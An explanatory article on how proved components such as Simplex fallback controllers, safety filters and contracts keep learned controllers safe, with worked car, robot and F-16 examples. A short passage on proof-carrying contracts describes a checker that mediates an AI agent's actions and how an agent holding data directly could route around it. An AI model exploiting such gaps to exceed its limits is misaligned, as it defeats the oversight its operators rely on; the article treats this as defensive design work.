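# Verified components inside learned AI systems: how guarantees are kept and lost

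## What does it mean for a component to be verified?

A verified component is a part of a system for which someone has proved a stated property under stated assumptions. It may be a braking routine in a car, the core of an operating system or a few layers of a neural network. Engineers verify components because they can rarely verify a whole system. The software that steers a self-driving car or a drone increasingly comes from machine learning and is too large and irregular for anyone to prove much about it, but a small program that runs alongside it may be simple enough for a complete proof. The value of that proof to the whole system depends on how the components fit together.

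Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft or a car, the plant. Its state is the set of numbers that determine how it will respond to what happens next. For a car, these are roughly its position, speed and heading. A controller reads the state, or an estimate of it, and picks an action such as a steering angle, often many times a second. Machine-learning researchers call the rule that maps states to actions a policy. In a learned controller, the policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error. The training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It is hard to prove things about the finished policy, largely because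 nobody writes it down as rules.

### Specifications, proofs, tests and runtime checks

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. A safety specification has to account for what could happen next as well as the system's present state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car heading for a wall. The specification must require that the car can still stop in time. The obvious specification, that the car is not touching the wall, would be met even by a car two feet away at 100 miles an hour.

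A proof that a system meets its specification covers every case the mathematical description allows, including cases nobody thought to test. For software, a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle can check each step of the proof mechanically.

A test covers only the cases someone runs. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) simulated 30 encounters between a warehouse robot and a worker crossing its path. One controller, which a language model had picked from a menu, kept the required 0.40 metres from the worker all 30 times. They then searched for harder conditions within the error bounds specified for the robot's other parts. Under those conditions, the same controller broke the limit in 6 of 22 runs and came as close as 0.14 metres to the worker.

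Thirty clean runs are weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system fails with probability p in each run, then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. After N clean runs, we can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is 9.5% for 30 runs. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure.

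A runtime check examines the current execution, so nobody has to predict which cases will occur, but it can use only what the sensors and software expose. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that some properties depend on hidden physical states or on future behaviour. Other properties take too long to compute between two control steps. The system also needs a response for when a check fails. Braking or refusing an action helps only if it leaves the plant safe, and showing that it does usually requires a proof.

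### A proof covers a model

In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked how much a correctness proof of that warning system would have helped. Programmers first model the problem, then write a program in the model's terms. The proof compares the program with a specification in those same terms, so if the model leaves out the moon, the proof cannot reveal the omission. Smith concluded that proving all such systems correct would give no one reason to feel safer.

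That is a drastic conclusion, as Ladkin remarks in a discussion of the essay. A milder reading is that a proof lets people trust a shorter list of assumptions instead of the whole system. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives such a list for an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. The assumptions include that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works to its specification, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. The proof no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit, but the list is short enough for people to review.

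Experience with lean-zip, a compression program, favours the milder reading. Its central theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer had an AI agent attack lean-zip with automatically generated inputs. More than 105 million runs revealed no memory faults in the verified code, but they did reveal a crash in the routine that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified, and a memory overflow in the runtime library that every Lean program relies on.

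### Contracts and the links between components

A contract states that if an assumption A holds of a component's inputs and surroundings, then a guarantee G, the proved property, holds of its outputs. When A is false, the component satisfies its contract whatever it does, so the proof is still correct but doesn't limit how the component behaves.

Put some numbers on the car and the wall. The car starts well back and drives at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by at least 8 metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A camera program estimates the distance to the wall and passes the estimate to a braking program, which brakes once the estimate falls to 25.5 metres. Their contracts are:

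- Camera program: if the lens is clean and the light is good (A₁), the estimate is within 0.3 metres of the truth (G₁).
- Braking program: if the estimate is within 0.5 metres of the truth (A₂), and the speed and brakes are as stated (B), the car stops before the wall (G₂).

An error of at most 0.3 metres is also at most 0.5, so G₁ implies A₂, and therefore G₂ holds whenever A₁ and B do. Neither component's contract covers the step from G₁ to A₂, so somebody has to check it separately. If the camera program is replaced by one with errors of up to 0.8 metres, both programs still satisfy their contracts, but the car may start braking at 24.7 metres and hit the wall. No component guarantees B, so it becomes an assumption of the whole chain. If ice halves the braking, the car reaches the wall at about 14 metres per second, even though both proofs are correct.

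Phan, Yang and colleagues use the same rule in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* to prove that a small rover never runs out of power. When the battery runs low, the rover's planner sends it back to the last charging station. This works only if the trip back uses no more energy than the trip out. Only the backup navigation controller guarantees this, so navigation has to switch to it at the same moment the planner turns the rover back.

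In many machines, a component's output also affects whether its own inputs are reliable. The localization software in Damera and colleagues' robot gives an accurate resting position only if the robot has turned no faster than 1.0 radian per second in the two seconds before it stops. A controller that turned the robot at 1.2 radians per second passed every test of its own requirement, because the requirement didn't include the limit and the tests replaced the localization software with an ideal stand-in. In all nine runs of the full simulation, the robot stopped 0.26 metres from its dock and reported success.

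Contracts also determine when one component may replace another. The new component must work wherever the old one did and guarantee at least as much there. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines this relation, which is known as refinement. An engineer who can show refinement does not have to redo the proof of the rest of the system.

### Proved, compiled and checked

People use "verified" loosely for components backed by different kinds of evidence. A proof that a component is correct covers every output the component can produce while the proof's assumptions hold.

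A compiled component is a program that a compiler has translated into another form, such as machine code or, in some research on transformers (the kind of network behind language models), neural-network weights. Translation alone doesn't verify the component, because the original program may be wrong and the compiler may change its meaning. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) documents such a change in Lean. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position in a string, a slicing function returned the empty string according to its logical definition, but its compiled code returned the entire string. The security company used that contradiction to derive a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof needed an option that adds the compiler to the things a user must trust, so Lean's core proof checker was not at fault. Lean's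 developers fixed the mismatch within days. An engineer can rule out such mismatches by proving the compiler correct once, or by checking each translated output against its source, which is often easier.

For other components, a separate program checks the outputs at run time, and the component itself is not proved correct. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that spend money or handle documents. The agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to every action it requests, showing that the action respects the agreed limits, and a small checker rejects any action whose proof fails. The guarantee depends on the checker and on the description of what each action does, so it holds even if the agent makes mistakes or tries to exceed the limits. The checker cannot make the agent useful, though, because an agent that never finds an acceptable proof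 stays within the limits without finishing its job.

### Where the verified part sits

Engineers can place a verified component beside the learned part, after it or inside it.

A verified component can sit beside a learned controller as a fallback. It is a simple controller, proved to keep the plant safe if the plant starts in any of a known set of states, and it takes over when the learned controller is about to move the plant out of that set. Switching logic decides at each step which controller acts. This is the Simplex architecture, a standard design in safety-critical control.

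A verified component placed after the learned controller is a safety filter. It receives the current state and the controller's proposed action, lets the action through if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe one, usually the nearest.

The component is a module in a larger network, called the host model. It might add two numbers exactly or run a small algorithm, taking its inputs from learned layers and passing its results to other learned layers.

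The placements differ most in mediation, which is whether every action must pass through the verified component before it takes effect. An older version of this idea in computer security is the reference monitor, which controls access to a system's data. Under the US government's text, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, the monitor must be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse.

A filter provides mediation if it sits on the only path to the motors or brakes. In the fallback design, the switching logic provides mediation under the same condition, while the fallback controller may sit idle for hours. Ciliberto and colleagues stress how easily a path around the checker can defeat mediation. In their example, an agent arranging a family's travel never receives the contents of the passport. It can only ask a tool to send the document, and the checker can inspect the recipient.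 If the agent had a copy, it could send the passport anywhere without making a request that the checker could inspect.

Mediation also makes the guarantee independent of the learned part. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, however complex it becomes.

A module inside a network does not normally mediate the output in this way. Suppose the host model contains an exact adder that receives 7 and 5 and returns 12. Later layers combine the 12 with everything else the network has computed, and their weights determine whether the network outputs 12 or some other number. The theorem about the adder is still true, but it does not guarantee the network's answer. A designer could make the adder mediate the output by wiring the network so that the answer comes only from the adder, but learned layers would still determine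 which numbers it adds.

### From a component's proof to a system's guarantee

A proof about one component supports a guarantee about the whole system only if four conditions hold together.

1. The specification is right. Hobbs and colleagues separate verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"), and a proof answers only the question about verification. Damera and colleagues measured what a poor specification costs. Of the 384 controllers on their menu, a requirement that described only the robot's mission admitted 112, and 88 of those broke the system's own requirement when the neighbouring parts worked at the edge of their tolerances. A requirement that included what the neighbours assume admitted 12, all of them safe, though it turned away at least as many safe ones.

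2. The inputs and surroundings meet the assumption, and go on meeting it. In a related experiment with 288 controllers, Damera and colleagues let the robot's position error at rest grow from 0.05 to 0.20 metres. The number of safe controllers fell from 24 to zero, although nobody had touched a controller.

3. The deployed code matches the model in the proof. On some processors seL4's developers use an automatic tool to verify the machine code itself, so the compiler drops off their list of assumptions. For a neural network, "code" has to include the weights, the number format and the chip that does the arithmetic.

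4. The component has authority over the outcome. Zheng and colleagues distinguish a learned controller's capability from its authority: it can propose whatever it likes, but its proposals reach the plant only while the conditions for safety hold. A filter or a switch on the only path to the plant can enforce that. An exact module whose result the later layers are free to ignore cannot.

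## How does a verified fallback controller keep an unverified one safe?

The fallback design began as a way to change a factory's software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had found how to raise a plant's yield and quality with a minor change to its control program. The line manager refused to install the change because the technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

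Critical systems of the time usually ran copies of one program on several computers and took a majority vote. Identical copies share the same bugs, and voting makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old program outvotes the new one, even if the new one is better. If they upgrade a majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues proposed using two controllers that may behave differently as long as both meet the same safety requirements. The trusted controller stands by while the new one runs. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by moving its base, and invited audiences to put bugs into the running control software. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used to make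 semiconductors.

Sha gave the general argument in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Foo's lecture slides summarize. Suppose a program of complexity C, written with effort E, works with probability e^(−C/E). With C = 1 and E = 10, that probability is 0.90. If three teams each get a third of the effort, each program works with probability 0.74, and a majority vote among them is right with probability 0.83. Voting does better than a single program only once the total effort roughly doubles, and then only if the teams make independent mistakes. A component one tenth as complex works with probability 0.98 on half the original effort. Sha concluded that effort is best spent on a simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions.

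His example for ordinary software is sorting. Suppose programmers can verify a slow bubble sort but not a fast quicksort. They can run quicksort and pass its output to bubble sort. If quicksort worked, bubble sort finishes in one pass. If it didn't, bubble sort still puts the list in order, provided quicksort only misplaced items and didn't lose any. A physical plant is harder to protect because nobody can undo a crash, so the simple controller has to take over while it can still prevent one.

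### One control cycle

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, write the design as a loop that runs once per control cycle:

1. The sensors report the plant's current state.
2. The high-performance controller proposes an action, and the fallback controller computes its own.
3. The switching logic uses a model of the plant to work out every state the plant could reach by the next check if it carried out the high-performance controller's action.
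4. If all those states lie in the recoverable region, the switching logic sends that action to the plant. Otherwise it sends the fallback controller's action.

The switching logic has to check whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from the next state. Checking only that the next state is safe is not enough, since a car just short of a wall may be moving too fast to stop.

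The fallback controller doesn't have to be able to do the high-performance controller's job, an asymmetry that Zheng and colleagues call fundamental to the design. A car's fallback may only be able to pull over and stop, which makes it much easier to verify than a controller that can drive across a city.

### The safety proof

Call the recoverable region R. The proof needs two facts about it:

- R contains no unsafe state.
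- If the plant is in R and the fallback controller acts, the plant stays in R, whatever disturbances the model allows.

Suppose the plant starts in R. If it is in R at one check, it will also be in R at the next. If the high-performance controller's action passes the test, every state the plant could reach by the next check is in R. If the action fails, the fallback controller keeps the plant in R. By induction, the plant is in R, and therefore safe, at every check.

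The plant must also be safe between checks. A robot could clip an obstacle and be clear of it before the next check. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore make violations permanent in their model. Once a simulated run has broken the specification, it can never return to a safe state, so the next check will find the violation. They enforce deadlines the same way, by adding a clock to the state and counting a missed deadline as unsafe.

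The proof doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works, so engineers can change that controller freely. The proof does assume that the plant starts in R, that the model covers everything the real plant can do, and that the switching logic finishes its calculation on time and controls the only path to the motors.

### A car approaching a wall

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and its fallback controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At speed v the car needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at its current speed. R is the set of states in which the gap to the wall is at least the stopping distance. R has the second property because braking shortens the gap and the remaining stopping distance by the same amount.

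The switching logic runs every 0.1 seconds, and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the high-performance controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check:

- The car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres.
- Its speed rises to 20.3 metres per second.
- From that speed it needs 20.3²/10 = 41.209 metres to stop.

The total is 43.224 metres, so the fallback controller must take over when the gap falls to about 43.2 metres. With a gap of between 40 and 43.2 metres, the car can still stop, but it might not be able to after accelerating for another tenth of a second.

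The switching logic can switch to the fallback a little later if it takes the proposed action into account. If the high-performance controller proposes to hold the car's speed, and the car will certainly do so, the threshold is 2 + 40 = 42 metres.

If rain reduces the car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, the same calculation gives 20.3²/8 + 2.015, or about 53.5 metres. A car that waits until 43.2 metres to switch hits the wall at between 7 and 9 metres per second, depending on what it did just before the switch. The proof is valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the car has in the rain. The switching logic would not detect the problem in time, because its model still places the car in the recoverable region when the fallback controller takes over. When the car leaves that region soon afterwards, it is already braking as hard as it can.

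If the designer assumed wet roads all year round, the car would be safe in the rain, but on dry roads the fallback controller would take over 10 metres too early. Every Simplex design involves this trade-off. The region must be small enough to be safe, but making it any smaller means the fallback replaces the better controller unnecessarily.

### Computing the recoverable region

The car's region can be written as one short formula because the car has only two state variables and its fallback does only one thing. For most plants, finding the region is the hardest part of the design. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

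The classical method uses a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number, rather like an energy. V is zero at the state the fallback controller aims for and positive elsewhere, and it falls while the fallback controller is acting. So if the fallback controller takes over when V ≤ c, the plant stays in the set of states where V ≤ c. The engineer picks the largest c for which that whole set lies within the plant's safety limits.

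For a linear plant under a linear fallback controller, the state x changes at the rate Ax for some matrix A. We can take V(x) = xᵀPx, where P solves AᵀP + PA = −Q for a positive definite matrix Q, meaning that xᵀQx is positive for every nonzero x. If the fallback is stable, P is positive definite too. V then falls at the rate xᵀQx, and the set V ≤ c is an ellipsoid. As Foo explains, standard optimization tools can find the largest ellipsoid inside the limits. Testing whether a state is in it takes only a few multiplications.

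An ellipsoid fills a box poorly, though. The largest ellipse inside a rectangle covers 79% of it, and the largest ellipsoid inside a six-dimensional box covers only 8%. The fallback controller may well recover from states near the corners, but an ellipsoid leaves them out. There is no such direct method for nonlinear plants.

Reachability analysis can find recoverable regions with more irregular shapes. A program starts from a set of states and computes every state the plant could reach under the fallback controller, continuing until it finds no new ones. If the resulting set contains no unsafe state, it is a recoverable region.

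Maderbacher and colleagues point out that no algorithm can compute these sets exactly for every system that mixes continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. Practical tools compute slightly larger sets instead, which is safe because they still include every dangerous state the plant could reach. But the excess builds up from step to step, until the computed set includes crashes that could never happen or grows without end. The proof then fails for starting states from which the plant could in fact recover, and the designer has to leave them out of the region. The computation also becomes harder with every state variable. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes an explosion in the number of states and large approximation errors in high-dimensional systems.

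One solution is to do some of the work while the system is running, when the program needs to consider only the present state. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines a region computed in advance with a short reachability computation in each cycle. For an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, this more than doubled the region that could be verified. The computation ran on small embedded processors, but it has to finish before the next action is due, which is hard to guarantee for a complicated plant.

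Sha argued in 2001 that a fallback controller built for stability can usually recover from more states than the high-performance controller visits, so it should seldom have to take over. That may be true of the states from which the fallback can actually recover, but the switching logic can rely only on those for which recovery has been proved.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

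*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that needs no verified fallback controller. An unverified planner takes the high-performance controller's proposed action and adds further commands that should bring the plant to safety. The switching logic simulates the whole plan and accepts it if the plant stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever. It then stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the plan fails the test, or the test takes too long, the switching logic carries out the next command of the stored plan.

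Suppose our car is 42.5 metres from the wall on a dry road. The plan "hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop" needs 42 metres, so the switching logic accepts it. At the next check the gap is 40.5 metres. Starting the same plan again would need 42 metres, so the switching logic rejects it and continues with the plan it already accepted. The next command in that plan is to brake, which needs 40 metres.

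The induction is now about the stored plan, which is safe at the start. Only another safe plan can replace it, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after part of it has been carried out. The system therefore stays safe even if both the high-performance controller and the planner are wrong, as long as the plant model, the program that checks the plans, and the first stored plan are right.

A checker that rejects every new plan is safe, but it always overrules the high-performance controller. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions for the controller never to be overruled. Each of the controller's actions must leave some safe plan available, the planner must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker must accept all safe plans. Real planners and checkers fall short of these conditions, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

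In one case study, twelve simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The switching logic rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units; the required minimum was 1.7.

The other case study uses a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft, all flying towards the centre of a circle. The planner is a set of neural networks that compress an existing collision-avoidance system, whose original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers had designed that system mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the plan checker set to require 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen.

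In a test with four aircraft, both the networks alone and the checked version were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked version let them come within 1,600 feet of each other. The checker intervened less because it overrode the direct route only as far as the limit required.

A half-foot margin is believable only in a simulation where the checker's model and the simulated aircraft are identical. The real protection comes from requiring 1,500 feet when 500 would be enough. Speed also limits the checker. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so one processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn can look about seven seconds ahead in each two-second decision step. Each aircraft needs almost two minutes to cross the circle, so long plans would need more processors or faster code. When the checker runs out of time,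 the aircraft are still safe, but they follow the old plan.

### Handing control back and enlarging the region

In many early designs, the fallback controller kept control permanently once it took over. That is acceptable when a factory is testing an upgrade, but a robot is not much use if one mistake permanently disables its best controller. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture (2020) returns control to the neural network when it is safe to do so, and uses the incident to retrain the network while the system is running. They tested it on several systems, including a rover crossing a field of obstacles and an artificial pancreas. Retraining does not invalidate the safety proof, because the proof does not depend on the network's weights. The proof also doesn't establish whether the network learns the right behavior from being overruled, and the same question arises for filters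 that correct individual actions.

The adaptive design of Maderbacher and colleagues enlarges the recoverable region without changing the high-performance controller. In their example, the plant's state is a single number x, which must stay between −3 and 8. In each cycle, x either rises by 2 or falls by 1. The fallback controller lowers x when it is between 0 and 5 and raises it when it is between −5 and 0. The first proof, made before the system starts, covers only −1 to 2.

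At x = 2, the high-performance controller issues a command that would move the plant up to 4. The ordinary switching logic would block it. The adaptive version checks whether the fallback controller could keep the plant safe from 4, finds that it could, and extends the region to [−1, 4]. Later the high-performance controller issues a command that would take the plant to 6. The fallback controller's only rule there is to continue as before, so a rising plant would go past 8. The program then searches for a short series of commands that would bring the plant back into the region. "Down, down" takes it from 6 to 4, so the program adds this to the fallback controller as a new rule. After one more repair, the region reaches 8.

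The program changes the fallback controller only after proving that the new rule works, so the two properties of R still hold after each change. If the computer is too slow to finish these proofs within a cycle, it can switch to the fallback controller for now and add the result to the region later. Because the proofs are stored, the system needs fewer new ones as it learns which states its high-performance controller tends to visit. Black-Box Simplex, by contrast, checks a new plan in every cycle, even in situations it has been in before.

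### Choosing among several fallback controllers

A slow, careful fallback controller can often recover from more states than a fast one, but it takes longer. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) use both kinds in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, for a delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of a path along a sidewalk. The high-performance controller may act as long as at least one fallback controller could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, a slower fallback hands over to a faster one as soon as the robot enters the faster one's region.

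They tried 24 settings of a path-following program and kept two, which drive the robot at 1 and 1.5 metres per second. For each setting, they first proved that a small ellipse around the path is stable. They then divided the surrounding states into cells and kept those from which the robot provably enters the ellipse without leaving the one-metre limit. This took about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop. They did this separately for different ranges of path curvature, so the robot can use a larger region on a gentle bend than on a path that might bend sharply either way.

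That gain depends on a new assumption, that the robot knows how sharply the path will bend. When it estimated the curvature from a short stretch of path, noise caused needless switches. A longer stretch smoothed out the noise but could make a sharp bend look gentler. The experimenters used the longer stretch on the real robot, accepting some risk of missing a sharp bend to reduce needless switches.

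They tested the design by reversing the high-performance controller's steering for a few seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the switching logic looked one cycle ahead, or 0.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. The results changed when the robot had to deal with wheel slip and other effects that the equations leave out:

| How far the switching logic looks ahead | Largest deviation, simulator with wheel slip | Largest deviation, real robot | Fallback interventions, real robot | Interventions that broke the 1-metre limit |
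|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The table covers circular paths, and its real-robot counts are totals across all settings and curvatures. According to the proof, looking 0.05 seconds ahead is enough, but on the real robot that failed in more than half of the interventions. Looking further ahead fixed the problem, but the experimenters found how far by trial and error, and the proof does not cover it. Even if we treat the 70 clean interventions as independent, we can only say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 4% of interventions would fail. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip and motor delay to the proof.

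The same robot then followed an urban test track under the control of a neural network that had learned from a human driver. The switching logic used a 0.6-second lookahead. In three runs the robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres, and the fallback controllers took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The switching logic took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most in each 50-millisecond cycle, so computation time was not a problem here.

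### Sensor error, delay and repeated switching

The proof is about the plant's actual state, but the switching logic has only a measurement of it. If the measurement may be wrong, the logic has to account for every state consistent with it. Suppose our car's distance sensor can be off by 0.5 metres and its speedometer by 0.2 metres per second. When the speedometer reads 20 metres per second, the car may be travelling at 20.2, and the wall may be half a metre closer than measured. On a dry road, this raises the threshold from 43.2 to about 44.6 metres.

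Mehmood and colleagues made the same kind of allowance for seven robots, whose combined state has 28 variables. Their program computed all the positions the robots might reach, given the uncertainty, in about 1.5 milliseconds. Adding random disturbances at every step raised the time to about 2 milliseconds. The method needs a known bound on the error, and there may be no such bound when a sensor fails outright. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, worked with model cars that collided because a camera system misjudged their positions. In the redesigned version, the camera system also reports the uncertainty in its position estimates, and the cars stop if it is too high.

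Delay raises the threshold more than modest sensor errors do. If the car's brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and the car can keep accelerating in the meantime, the threshold rises to 49.8 metres. Some delay comes from the design itself. Sha and colleagues describe a version with three computers, in which two monitor the one in charge and can vote to replace it. They prove that the replacement happens within twice the longest sampling period after the fault becomes detectable. A designer has to include that time when calculating the region.

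Another problem is that control may pass back and forth between the two controllers. Suppose the fallback controller takes over our car 43.224 metres from the wall and brakes for one cycle, a tenth of a second. The car is then doing 19.5 metres per second with 41.25 metres to go. The threshold at that speed is 41.17 metres, so the test passes and the high-performance controller gets the car back. The proof allows this, and the car will not hit the wall, but the passengers would feel it, and rapid switching wears out machinery.

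The usual solution is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside the small ellipse around the path, with V below a chosen fraction of its value at the edge. Changing that fraction between 0.8, 0.9 and 1 made no clear difference in their simulations, probably because the ellipse was already far from the boundary at which the fallback takes over. They also let the robot switch only to a faster fallback controller during a recovery, which limits the number of switches.

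### Faults that affect both controllers

A fallback controller is useless if the fault that stops the high-performance controller stops it too. The high-performance controller might crash the operating system, overwrite the fallback's memory or use up all the processor time. To guard against these faults, Sha and colleagues' 1995 design normally runs each application in its own memory, gives the safety controller priority on the processor, and can route all commands to the plant's devices through that controller. With three computers, the system survives even if an attacker fully controls one. The 2001 version also gives the fallback side a minimal operating system and simple, well-tried hardware.

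Mehmood and colleagues recommend putting unverified controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash a shared operating system. Bak (2009) designed the hardware and software together in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*. Separate computers do not help when a part that both controllers depend on fails, such as a sensor, a motor or a car's brakes.

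A proof may also stop holding when the plant is damaged, for example when an aircraft loses part of a wing. To address this, *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from its model, and a fallback controller that tolerates such departures up to a limit. The designer still has to choose that limit in advance, and raising it generally shrinks the recoverable region.

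## What has the fallback design achieved on real aircraft, cars and robots?

Since late 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with a fallback controller that takes over from the human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they pass out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

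### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Auto GCAS uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the high-performance controller and the pull-up is the fallback controller. The pilot can override the pull-up, so the system does not have full mediation.

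Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He did not respond to a cockpit warning or his instructor's radio calls. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By Lockheed Martin's account, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

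Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). This order helps explain why the system waits until the last moment to take over. An earlier takeover would leave more room for error, but it would also interrupt pilots who dive or fly low on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues write that Auto GCAS must not act during landing, refuelling or low-speed flight, or when one of its subsystems has failed, so it does not protect the pilot at those times.

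Much of the evidence for the system comes from flight tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, finishing over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. These flights tested the sensors, map, software and aircraft together, which a proof about the software alone would not do. They still didn't find every problem. *Fruits of Labor*, in the same magazine, reports that the test squadron was working on fixes for problems that turned up in the field after the system entered service.

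AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In December 2026, the head of its Israeli subsidiary gave the count as 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Twelve aircraft is about one a year. The F-35 began receiving Auto GCAS in 2019, and the US Navy will start installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

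A save is a takeover that probably prevented a crash. Counts of saves leave out needless takeovers and crashes the system failed to prevent, so they cannot show how often the system takes over or how often it fails.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test experimental flight controllers, including learned ones. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used it to test Guardrails, a run-time assurance system that can supervise a human or a learned controller. Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these flights.

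Guardrails needs a model of the aircraft, a function h(x) that is negative when state x breaks a limit, and a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. It also needs a small set of states in which the backup manoeuvre is known to keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. A second function, h_b(x), is at least zero inside that set. In flight, the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre for the next T seconds. If x_θ is the simulated state after θ seconds, the safety margin is

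h_I(x) = min{ h_b(x_T), the smallest value of h(x_θ) for θ between 0 and T }.

If the margin is at least zero, the backup manoeuvre would break no limit and end inside the small safe set. Suppose an aircraft is diving through 6,000 feet and must stay above 5,000. If the backup manoeuvre would bottom out at 5,300 feet, the margin is at most 300 feet, although the aircraft is still 1,000 feet above the limit. Singletary and colleagues state a theorem that the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft in the set of states with a margin of at least zero, so this set is a recoverable region in the sense of the Simplex proof.

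Auto GCAS takes full control when it acts, whereas Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup command. The mixture depends on a number λ, which ranges from 0 (only the pilot's command) to 1 (only the backup command). Guardrails raises λ as the aircraft approaches the edge of the region, so the pilot loses control gradually. Many other filters solve an optimization problem at each step to find the safe command closest to the pilot's. If such a filter gets its region by simulating a backup manoeuvre, it must also calculate how the margin changes with every state variable. Blending avoids this calculation, which is slow for a detailed aircraft model.

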